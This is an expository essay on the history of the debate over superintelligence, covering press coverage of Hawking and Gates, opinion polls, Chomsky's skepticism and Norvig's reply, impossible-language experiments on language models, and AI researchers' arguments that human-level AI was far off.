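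Hawking gave his best-known warning in a BBC interview on December 2, 2014. The interviewer had asked about his new speech system, which learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. Hawking said that the primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported his explanation that full AI would redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. His explanation restated Good's intelligence explosion but left out the part of the argument about goals, so a reader could not tell why a machine that outpaced people would also harm them.

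The French news agency AFP compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films in a report that Space Daily reprinted as *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). *Stephen Hawking*, in the London business paper City A.M., described him as warning of "the robot revolution". It added that robots were continually getting smarter and that a program had passed the Turing test that June. The program was a chatbot that had fooled a third of the judges in short typed conversations while posing as a teenage boy. Hawking hadn't said when full AI might arrive, but a reader of the City A.M. story would think it was close.

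For balance, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was "less pessimistic". Carpenter thought people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". But he expected full AI within the next few decades, and said nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. Carpenter was more hopeful than Hawking, but both thought superintelligence was possible and might be fatal.

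Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote while answering questions on Reddit on January 28, 2015, that he was among those concerned about superintelligence. He expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. He thought the machines' intelligence would become a concern a few decades later, and he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

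Two days later the magazine Popular Science responded with an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Yoshua Bengio made his suggestion about a wall of complexity in that article, and said that "we just don't know enough" to do more than make informed guesses.

### "Possible" and "soon"

In his 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, Brundage complained that the media were full of mischaracterizations of Bostrom and the people who endorsed him. He meant opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do. One of his examples, from Business Insider, gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that intelligent robots "will one day kill us all".

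The limits of current programs are a good reason to doubt that superintelligence is near, but they don't refute Bostrom's argument, which, as Brundage pointed out, didn't depend on its being near. Gates, too, had put the danger decades in the future. Brundage named only two pieces that made this mistake, and he admired the book, so his review doesn't show how common the mistake was. One possible source of it is the headlines about Musk and Hawking, because a writer who knew only those would think both men were predicting something definite.

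More careful accounts were available, such as the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), which began with a survey in which leading AI scientists strongly expected human-level AI this century but thought it very hard to say when. Such accounts had little effect on the tone of the debate. The New Yorker's explanation was that the debate took place on blogs and in the popular press instead of in peer-reviewed journals, so both sides were caricatured and headlines were about either doom or a reprieve.

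### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how coverage had changed over a much longer period. Ethan Fast was at Stanford and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected every article that The New York Times had published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than three million in all.
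2. They picked out the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left about 8,000.
3. They paid three people to read each paragraph. The readers scored its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism, and marked whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears.
4. They counted an article as expressing a fear if even one reader had marked it in one paragraph, and worked out what share of each year's AI articles expressed it.

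Coverage of AI reached its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, more than four years before the warnings by Hawking and Musk. Throughout the thirty years of the study, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the study's last years, and fears about jobs also increased sharply. Because both optimistic and pessimistic coverage grew, a reader in 2015 could easily have thought the press was unusually gloomy about AI, even though most of its articles were hopeful.

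The figure for loss of control is less reliable than the others. The readers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could change a year's result. Counting a paragraph when only one reader marked it also lets in mistakes. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, and found that about 81% of the marked paragraphs expressed it. Requiring two readers to agree would have removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

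They also trained a program on the marked paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise in fears of losing control. This is some evidence that the trend extended beyond one newspaper, though Reddit's users were not typical of the public.

### What the polls found

YouGov, a polling company, surveyed Americans soon after Hawking's interview and published *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) on December 15. Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by telephone between March 30 and April 2, 2015. In March 2016, Business Insider reported on another YouGov survey, conducted for the British Science Association, in *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016).

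| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2014 | Would AI lead to the end of humanity, as Hawking had warned it could? | Probably would 27%, probably would not 50% |
| Monmouth, spring 2015 | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | Very 16%, somewhat 28%, not too 28%, not at all 27% |
| YouGov for the British Science Association, Business Insider, March 2016 | Does the rise of AI threaten humanity's long-term survival? | Yes 36% |

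The differences probably come mostly from the questions. A person can worry about something without thinking it probable, so Monmouth's 44% who were worried and YouGov's 27% are compatible. The two American polls are harder to reconcile on age. YouGov found that 38% of people under 30 expected AI to end humanity, compared with 17% of those over 65. Monmouth found that 42% of people under 35 were worried, compared with 49% of those aged 55 and over. Education mattered more than age in Monmouth's poll, where 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates.

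YouGov also found that 78% of the Americans it polled thought it at least somewhat likely that scientists would develop full AI some day, and 68% thought they were at least somewhat likely to live to see it. Only a minority thought such machines would be fatal. Many of the AI researchers who criticized the warnings, by contrast, said there was no need to worry because such machines were so far away.

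It isn't clear that the warnings had made people more afraid. In spring 2015 only 12% of Monmouth's respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard nothing. Those who had heard a lot were no more worried about extinction (44%) than those who had heard nothing (47%). Many Americans had distrusted AI long before. In 1987 another polling firm asked whether it would do more harm than good, and 39% said more harm. When Monmouth repeated the question in 2015, the figure was 42%, although the share expecting more good had fallen from 20% to 11%. Monmouth had no earlier figure for extinction, so its poll can't show whether that particular fear had grown.

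This worry has grown since. In the Monmouth University Poll (2023), 805 adults were asked the same question about extinction in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and 55% were worried. The 11-point increase is more than sampling error would easily explain. Answers about harm and good had hardly changed. In another poll that year, YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

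By September 2026 Americans had also begun to divide politically over whether AI might end humanity. In 2023 liberals and conservatives had been about equally concerned, at 42% and 45%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. That month the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival.

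In a third September poll, for the news organization Politico, 17% of 2,064 adults said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% that the risk was significant and 26% that it was moderate (The Blaze, 2026). Current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had just warned publicly about extinction, so these answers may partly reflect that week's news, as YouGov's first poll may have reflected Hawking's interview. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people feared that AI would harm people by acting on its own, but a larger share feared that people would use it to harm others.

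### Did famous people speak beyond their expertise?

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) examined press statements from 2014 to 2018 in which prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs presented AI as an existential threat. Galanos called them "expanding experts" because they were experts in other fields but their knowledge of AI was questionable. The study traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommended that governments consult AI researchers. A later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, described Hawking and Musk as having "little to no AI programming knowledge".

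The 2014 coverage supports part of this. Russell was an AI researcher, yet the Independent's headline named only Hawking. Musk had invested in AI companies, but investing in AI doesn't make someone an expert on it. The Independent's authors also had connections to the institutes they recommended, which fits Galanos's suggestion that researchers should look into such networks.

But AI researchers took part in the warnings too, and Russell helped write the first one. In 2009 The New York Times had reported on its front page that a group of computer scientists was debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz helped lead that discussion. In January 2015 the British computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt told The Guardian that even simple programs could become an existential risk if they ran on a large enough scale. Newspapers quoted such people less often than they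 quoted Hawking, so the imbalance resulted partly from what editors chose to print.

The relevant expertise also depends on the claim. People who build AI programs are well placed to judge what those programs can do now, which gives them some advantage in judging whether superintelligence is near. Whether superintelligence is possible is partly a question of physics. The Independent article supported its claim that it is possible with a statement about physical law, and three of its four authors were physicists. Whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous depends on arguments about goals and incentives, which programmers don't usually study.

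A rule that only AI researchers should be heard would also have silenced several of the best-known skeptics, including Chomsky, Pinker and Searle.

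## Chomsky: there is no theory of intelligence to build on

Noam Chomsky had watched AI research almost from its beginning, though he was not an AI researcher himself. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired him in 1955 to teach linguistics and philosophy and to work on machine translation. He recalled in AlterNet (2016) that researchers then believed they could program a computer to translate once they understood what a translator does. He thought this was "pie-in-the-sky", because nobody understood translation well enough.

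Chomsky became one of the most influential linguists of his time by arguing that children are born with a "universal grammar", a set of principles that every human language follows and that lets children learn a first language quickly from limited evidence. He thought anyone studying the mind should look for principles of this kind, and he judged AI by whether it had found any.

Chomsky explained his doubts about machine intelligence in talks and interviews, a piece at a time. Put together, they make this argument:

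1. A program is a theory, written in a notation that a computer can execute.
2. A theory that predicts without explaining gives no understanding.
3. To build a general intelligence, people need a theory of intelligence that does give understanding.
4. Nobody has one.
5. So a general intelligence is very far off.

### The argument in his own words

In an October 2013 interview, Chomsky told Nikola Danaylov, who ran a podcast about the singularity, that a program is "a theory written in an arcane, complex notation" (Danaylov 2013, *Noam Chomsky on AI*). He said people should therefore ask whether a program gives insight, as they would of any other theory, and that AI programs don't give any. He said we were "eons away" from designing "a theory of being smart". Danaylov's full title includes "The Singularity is Science Fiction!" That phrase isn't in the passage he quoted, but a blogger who discussed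 the interview that December also took it to be Chomsky's view.

At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in May 2011, Chomsky had explained what he meant by understanding. Steven Pinker, who chaired the panel, asked him about the growing use of statistics and large amounts of data in AI. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky answered that statistical methods had had some successes and many failures, and that the successes he knew of combined statistics with facts about how language works.

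His example was how a listener finds the words in continuous speech. In 1955 he had suggested that the next sound should be hard to predict at the end of a word and easier inside one. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, later showed that looking for English word boundaries this way mostly finds syllables. The method works much better when combined with the assumption that each word has one main stress.

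Chomsky complained that other researchers ignored the structure of language and called a program successful if it was good at "approximating unanalyzed data". He compared them to someone who films bees swarming and uses statistics to predict what the bees will do next. He said this might give better predictions than scientists who study bees can make, but the scientists wouldn't care, because they aren't trying to predict the swarm's next move.

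He developed the comparison in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), an interview with Yarden Katz for The Atlantic. He imagined replacing the physics department with a huge computer and feeding it endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. The computer would predict what happens next better than any physicist could, but it wouldn't produce the kind of understanding that Galileo got by thinking about balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist. Chomsky allowed that the statistical approach might lead to "some effective engineering".

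The argument therefore depends on its third step, because if statistics can produce effective engineering without understanding, it might also produce an intelligent machine. Chomsky came closest to explaining why it couldn't when he told Katz why he had doubted early AI. He said its researchers were trying to do things that required real understanding of systems they barely understood, and "you just can't get to that understanding by throwing a complicated machine ..."

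But that explains only why a machine wouldn't provide understanding, not why people must have the understanding before they can build the machine. Chomsky also uses "theory" in two senses. If every program is a theory, even one that gives no insight, then a program that behaved intelligently would be a theory of being smart even if nobody knew why it worked. His conclusion that such a program is eons away depends on the stricter sense, in which a theory explains something.

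### The four-year-old and the roundworm

Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover* reported on a video clip in which Chomsky said what would impress him. The article is undated, but it mentions a partnership that SoftBank and Honda announced on July 21, 2016, so it probably appeared that summer. The clip may be older.

Chomsky said in the clip that it was obvious in 1950 that a program would eventually beat a chess grandmaster. He argued that a hundred grandmasters could spend years working out what to do in every kind of position, and a program with their answers would beat a player who had half an hour to think. He said such a program was good for IBM but had "no intellectual interest". Getting a machine to do anything like "the creative activities that every four-year-old child can carry out" was quite different, and he didn't think anyone knew how to begin.

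He didn't list those activities. In his linguistics, the standard example of creativity is producing and understanding sentences that nobody has said before, which every speaker does all day. If that is the test, a program that converses freely comes close to passing it. The test is much harder if he also meant playing, exploring and inventing games, and he gave no way to score it.

In his remarks about chess, Chomsky in effect conceded that a machine could beat the best people in the world at something difficult without anyone needing a theory of how people think. He told AlterNet that someone might also be able to program what a trained radiologist does when looking at an X-ray. If enough of the skills people use at work turn out to be like chess and radiology, researchers could reach human-level AI without meeting his standard of understanding.

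Chomsky's roundworm example challenges a different route to AI, which is to copy the brain. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped the connections between them. But Chomsky told Katz that they still couldn't predict the worm's behavior, "maybe because you're looking in the wrong place." Kurzweil expected researchers to learn the brain's methods by scanning it, and Chalmers had argued that a close enough simulation of a brain would be AI. The human brain has nearly 90 billion neurons, so the failure to predict the worm's behavior was a good reason to doubt that either approach would succeed soon.

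The worm example doesn't show that simulation is impossible. A wiring diagram leaves out how strong each connection is and what chemicals are acting on the cells, and Chomsky himself said the worm's behavior might depend on complex chemical interactions. Biologists may have needed more data about the worm, a theory of what its neurons are doing, or both.

### His reading of Turing

Chomsky often cited the statement in Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence that the question "Can machines think?" is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". At the 2011 symposium, he compared the question to asking whether airplanes really fly or submarines really swim. In his view, people can extend the word "think" to machines if they like, but they won't be discovering a fact.

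A blog post called *Fair play for machines* (2013) accused Chomsky of using the sentence to make Turing look like a skeptic about AI. It argued that Turing cared a great deal about thinking machines, and that he set the question aside because prejudices about the words "machine" and "thinking" would keep people from judging a machine fairly. He expected those prejudices to fade by the end of the century. The post included a reply from a defender of Chomsky, who said Chomsky's point was only that Turing had treated the matter as a decision about words.

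The transcript of the symposium supports the defender. According to MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, Chomsky then said that Turing thought it would be a very good idea to set hard problems and try to build machines that could solve them. He also mentioned Turing's suggestion that people would think about thinking differently in fifty years. In the clip that Truthdig reported, he quoted the dismissive sentence without this context, so a listener could easily have misunderstood Turing's view.

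Even on Chomsky's reading, the point has little bearing on superintelligence, because Chalmers and Bostrom defined intelligence by what a machine can do. A submarine can cross an ocean whether or not anyone calls that swimming. Turing himself also expected machines to overtake people.

### Norvig's reply

Within a month of the symposium, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, published a long essay in reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. In it, he attributed five points to Chomsky and answered each. He has since reworded parts of the essay.

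| Chomsky's point, as Norvig understood it | Norvig's answer |
|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science. | It isn't the goal of science, but it is evidence that a model has got something right. |
| Describing the facts of language accurately is like collecting butterflies. Only the underlying principles matter. | Science needs both facts and theories, and scientists have spent most of their time gathering facts. |
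| Statistical models are incomprehensible. | Nobody can understand billions of numbers by reading them, but researchers can study where a model succeeds and fails. |
| People don't choose words by looking up probabilities. | The simplest models are wrong about this, but a listener has to work out what a speaker probably meant. |
| Statistical models can't learn language, so it must be innate. | The proof people cite concerns a different task from the one children face. People have some innate ability, but nobody knows how it works. |

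Some of Norvig's best evidence came from Chomsky's own examples. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not, although no English speaker had encountered either one. He concluded that probability couldn't explain the difference. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published between 1800 and 1954, before Chomsky's sentence existed. The model gave the grammatical version a probability about 10,000 times higher than the reversed one.

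Norvig also tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of text. "I before E" alone is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because words such as "science" and "society" outnumber the words that obey the exception. A table of letter sequences would predict spelling much better than either version, but Norvig admitted that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

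Norvig thought the real disagreement was between two approaches to statistics that the statistician Leo Breiman had described in 2001. Some statisticians assume that a fairly simple process produced their data and try to estimate its details. Others look for any function that predicts new data well, however complicated, without claiming that nature works the same way. Chomsky objected to the second approach. Norvig replied that language is messy and that a simple theory of it will be wrong.

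Some of Norvig's other arguments were weaker. He judged every article in the current issues of *Science* and *Cell* to be more about accurate modeling than insight, but warned that he might be biased. He also pointed out that statistical methods brought in trillions of dollars, but that doesn't show that they explain anything.

In Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, the linguist Mark Liberman, who had taken Chomsky's courses, objected to the story about the bees. Karl von Frisch won a Nobel Prize for working out how bees communicate. Liberman explained that von Frisch took up the subject because a scientist had concluded from laboratory experiments that bees were color-blind, which seemed absurd to anyone who had watched them among flowers. Von Frisch's student Martin Lindauer recorded what a single bee did throughout its 25-day life. Liberman thought that too little data had held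 bee researchers back, and that they would have welcomed the massive records Chomsky made fun of.

### Can engineering succeed before theory?

Norvig and Chomsky were arguing mainly about what counts as good science. The date of human-level AI depends more on whether people can build something before they understand it, and they often have. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of them in 1824. Farmers bred better animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Chalmers's point about evolution also applies here, because evolution produced human intelligence without a theory.

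Chomsky gave Katz another example, from MIT. When Chomsky arrived there in the 1950s, engineers learned how to build a circuit and picked up useful tricks from the math and physics departments. By the 1960s every engineer was studying basic science. He thought this might be because, for the first time in history, engineers had something important to learn from physics, and he said medicine had changed in the same way. But if he was right, engineers and doctors had managed for a long time without much help from theory.

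Some inventions do need theory first. Nobody would have built an atomic bomb by trial and error, which works best when a crude version does something useful and the builder can measure whether each change improves it. In 2012 it wasn't obvious whether intelligence would need a theory first. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also thought human-level AI was far off because researchers didn't understand intelligence.

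Language models have since provided strong evidence against Chomsky's assumption. A language model is a neural network that learns from enormous numbers of examples to predict the next piece of text. Its designers don't give it rules of grammar or a theory of meaning. This approach is very close to the project Chomsky ridiculed, with text in place of videotapes. Yet the models write fluent sentences that nobody has written before, and by 2026 they could also do long, difficult skilled work, though nobody has a theory that explains in detail how they do this.

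Chomsky may still be right that nobody has a theory of intelligence, and he did allow that engineering could be effective. But engineering has gone much further than "eons away" suggested, without the theory he thought it needed. Defending his timing now requires arguing that general intelligence depends on something that current AI systems lack and that more engineering won't supply.

Chomsky made that kind of argument in March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release, in a New York Times essay with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. According to Fortune (2023), they called the new chatbots "marvels of machine learning" but thought human-level AI was still far away. Their main complaint was that the programs "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Researchers can test this claim for language.

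### The "impossible languages" experiments

In the sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", the word "instinctively" goes with "swim", although "fly" is closer. English speakers connect it to the main verb, not the nearest one, without thinking about it. Chomsky held that the grammar of every human language depends on structure in this way, and that none has a rule such as "make a sentence negative by putting a word in third position". An impossible language is an invented one with rules of that kind. Chomsky cited experiments in which people worked out these rules the way they would solve a puzzle, without the usual activity in the brain's language areas.

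The 2023 essay said that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, they have no universal grammar, and studying them reveals little about how people learn to speak. The essay linked to one experiment, from 2020, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that an older type of network could learn grammatical agreement even from partly reversed sentences.

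In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim more thoroughly. They made several versions of a collection of English text, altering the sentences in each by a different rule, and trained a new copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each version. Some versions shuffled the words at random. Others used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, reversed all or part of the sentence, or moved a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural to four words after the verb.

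They measured learning by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Ordinary English always had the lowest perplexity in its group. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles. The reversed languages were much closer to English, and for the displaced verb marker the differences were very small.

They therefore looked at the verb marker more closely, using a measure called surprisal:

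S(w) = −log₂ p(w | the words before it)

A marker to which the model assigns a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal was lowest when the marker came right after the verb. The models with a counting rule also learned where the marker belonged, but less well. Kallini and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 is biased toward natural languages, probably because it learns most easily from words that are close together.

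Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read the same results as support for Chomsky. They pointed out that any learner would struggle with the shuffled languages, because a random shuffle has no word order to learn and a fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many different languages at once. But GPT-2 had learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English, and they argued that even one such success is enough to show that the model doesn't learn as people do.

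Tim Hunter, another linguist, objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues hadn't compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. This is a serious problem for the verb-marker test, because putting a marker immediately after the verb doesn't require knowledge of phrases either. The test therefore compares a short distance from the verb with a longer one.

Experiments in other languages weakened the original result. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on altered versions of each. In most cases the model learned the altered version as easily as the real one, and in some, more easily. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang and colleagues also found that models didn't separate real languages from impossible ones in comparisons across languages.

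Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tried larger models. The table gives the percentage by which perplexity rose when they altered the language. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1) | Llama 3.2 (3) | Qwen2.5 (0.5) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
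| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Words in even positions first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Reversal after a marker | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues concluded that larger models master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But their figures don't show that size is the main cause. The smallest Qwen model did better than a Llama model six times its size in every row of the results. The larger models had also been trained on trillions of words of ordinary text, so they were adapting what they had already learned, while Kallini's models learned each language from scratch. Jia's GPT-2 struggled badly with the late verb marker, which Kallini's learned with little difficulty, so the results depend heavily on how researchers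 set up the training.

The evidence about people is also mixed. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes a 1990s experiment with Christopher, who had an extraordinary gift for languages. Researchers taught him an invented language called Epun, and neither he nor the people in the comparison groups could learn the rules that ignored structure. But *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by some of Kallini's co-authors, reports that in the brain-scanning study Chomsky's side often cites, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. The reply suggests asking which biases help a learner with language, instead of whether a model can learn an impossible one.

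Chomsky's claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as natural ones is therefore too strong for thoroughly scrambled languages, but roughly right for reversed languages and many counting rules. He also said that this property of the models "can't be modified". *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to modify it by first training models on artificial structures that resemble human grammar. This made natural languages relatively easier for the models to learn, though in some tests they still learned the impossible language more easily.

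None of this helps much in predicting when superintelligence might arrive. The experiments test whether language models are good models of the human mind. A machine that could learn languages people can't would be less like a person but no less capable. Bostrom had left open how a superintelligence would work, including whether it would think like us.

### Timing and danger

Chomsky's argument, even if sound, concerns only how soon people could build a general intelligence, not whether they could or what it would do. He said people were eons away from a theory of being smart, which leaves open that they might eventually find one.

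In the clip that Truthdig reported, the interviewer asked Chomsky whether the singularity was at the top of his list of threats to human survival, along with climate change and nuclear war. "I've been listening to this for 60 years," he answered, and he complained that people had always promised computers that would do one thing or another in six months. This is a reason to distrust the promises and to worry about other threats first, but it isn't evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would be safe if someone built it.

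The symposium and the interviews with Katz and Danaylov took place before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so they can't be replies to the book. In the answers that Truthdig quoted, which came later or at least circulated later, Chomsky doesn't mention Bostrom or discuss what goals a machine might have. He may have answered Bostrom somewhere else, but his argument about theories of intelligence is not an answer, because Bostrom had said that his case didn't depend on a breakthrough being close.

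In the 2023 essay, Chomsky criticized AI for lacking morality, Fortune reported, and he thought this was one reason that chatbots weren't truly intelligent. The criticism fits Bostrom's case, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that is extremely capable and has no morality. He thought that possibility was a reason to be careful with truly intelligent machines.

When Chomsky discussed the harm automation might do, he focused on how its owners would use it. He told AlterNet that robots would be good if they freed workers for more creative tasks, and bad if companies used them to maximize profit and "throw people into the trash can".

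### How widely people took up his remarks

Chomsky's comments usually got a quick response. Technology Review reported on the 2011 symposium the next day, and Kurzweil's website, Kurzweil Library, carried a summary titled *Unthinking Machines* (2011). By the end of the month, users of the discussion site MetaFilter were debating Norvig's reply in a thread titled *Simulated Language* (2011), and Liberman's post about the bees had drawn 52 comments. Katz sought the Atlantic interview partly because of what Chomsky had said at MIT. In 2013 the futurist blog 33rd Square covered the Danaylov interview within three days, in *Noam Chomsky Calls The Singularity Science Fiction* (2013).

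These responses show that people interested in AI and language noticed him, but not how many others did or whether he changed anyone's mind about superintelligence. Most of the people who replied in 2011 argued about statistics and linguistics and didn't mention the singularity. *Fair play for machines* agreed with him that the singularity was science fiction, but its author had already argued against the idea, and the rest of the post attacked Chomsky for underrating existing AI.

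Chomsky's clearest influence was on research about language. Kallini and colleagues designed their experiments to test his claim, and the later studies used or criticized their method. By then some researchers thought the success of language models had discredited his whole approach. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, quotes the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi as declaring that "modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". Hao attributes the troubles of Chomsky's school less to a lack of rigor than to its limited social ambitions.

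## AI researchers who said it was too far away

Like Chomsky, who judged AI from outside the field, many researchers who built AI programs thought human-level machines were a long way off, but they argued from what their own programs could and couldn't do. They said that programs that each did one task well would not add up to general intelligence, and that faster computers would not provide what was missing. They also remembered the AI winters and feared that exaggerated claims would bring another.

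### The AAAI panel

AI researchers first responded as a group years before Hawking and Musk spoke up. In 2008 Eric Horvitz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, all of whom later joined the public debate. After months of discussion by email and phone, most of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast.

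Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the new technique of splicing genes, after halting some of their own experiments. The AI researchers chose the place partly for that reason, but they didn't think their situation was as urgent. In an interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. Its recommendations included the following:

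- Researchers should study ways to understand and verify what complex systems will do, so that fewer outcomes are unexpected.
- They should define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, which would help them judge how likely each one was. Only some members recommended this.
- They should tell people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and explain why scientists felt comfortable.
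- They should turn attention to nearer problems. The panel discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability for a machine's mistakes.

It was odd to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion when some members thought nobody had defined the term properly. Horvitz and Selman also gave few of the scientists' reasons for being comfortable, and no dates or probabilities. The version reprinted in a 2012 book on the singularity was still the interim report.

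David McAllester, who chaired the group that dealt with the pace of AI and the loss of control, sharply disagreed with the overall verdict. In July 2009 he said on the blog Computational Complexity that the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected two milestones: computers that people could easily talk to, and then a computer that could repeatedly improve itself.

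The press reported the meeting as a warning. The New York Times headlined its article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), though the article itself said the scientists thought a machine like HAL was a long way off. Horvitz told the newspaper he had felt the society would have to make some statement, because ideas about superintelligence were resonating with people much as the religious idea of the Rapture does. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, said the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about how much personal data companies and others were collecting.

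### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published a detailed argument, "The Singularity Isn't Near", in Technology Review. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked with him. They accepted that a singularity might occur one day but rejected Kurzweil's date of 2045.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument that a human-level machine needs the right software as well as fast hardware. People could develop that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these approaches would work by 2045.

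They expected a "complexity brake" to slow efforts to understand the brain. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance is harder than the last. *Existential risk from AI*, a web page that maps the argument, quotes them citing neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research as fields where breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule. They thought the slowdown would eventually end because the brain is finite and obeys physical laws.

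Suppose the effort that goes into brain research doubles every decade, but such a brake makes each major discovery take twice as much effort as the one before. Scientists will then make about one major discovery per decade. If each discovery takes three times as much effort as the last, they will make one about every sixteen years. So even if Kurzweil is right that computing power grows exponentially, understanding of the brain could grow only at a steady pace.

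Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain would still require understanding it. They said a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated the comparison.

Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* described an estimate by Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at Allen's institute. Koch estimated that working out the possible interactions among 2 million neurons in the visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even if the speed of the work kept improving as fast as computer chips had. But this counts every possible combination. If the brain consists of fairly independent modules, researchers can ignore most combinations, just as nobody studies a computer chip by testing every possible group of transistors.

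Allen and Greaves argued against the prospect of building a mind from scratch by pointing to how AI researchers worked. Children, they said, first acquire general knowledge of the world and then add detail about particular areas. AI researchers had done the reverse, building systems with deep knowledge of narrow areas and trying to get general ability by combining them, usually without success. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a former IBM executive who considered their reply to Kurzweil the most thoughtful, quoted this argument at length.

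Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that mostly sided with Allen, quoted long extracts from the rest of Kurzweil's reply.

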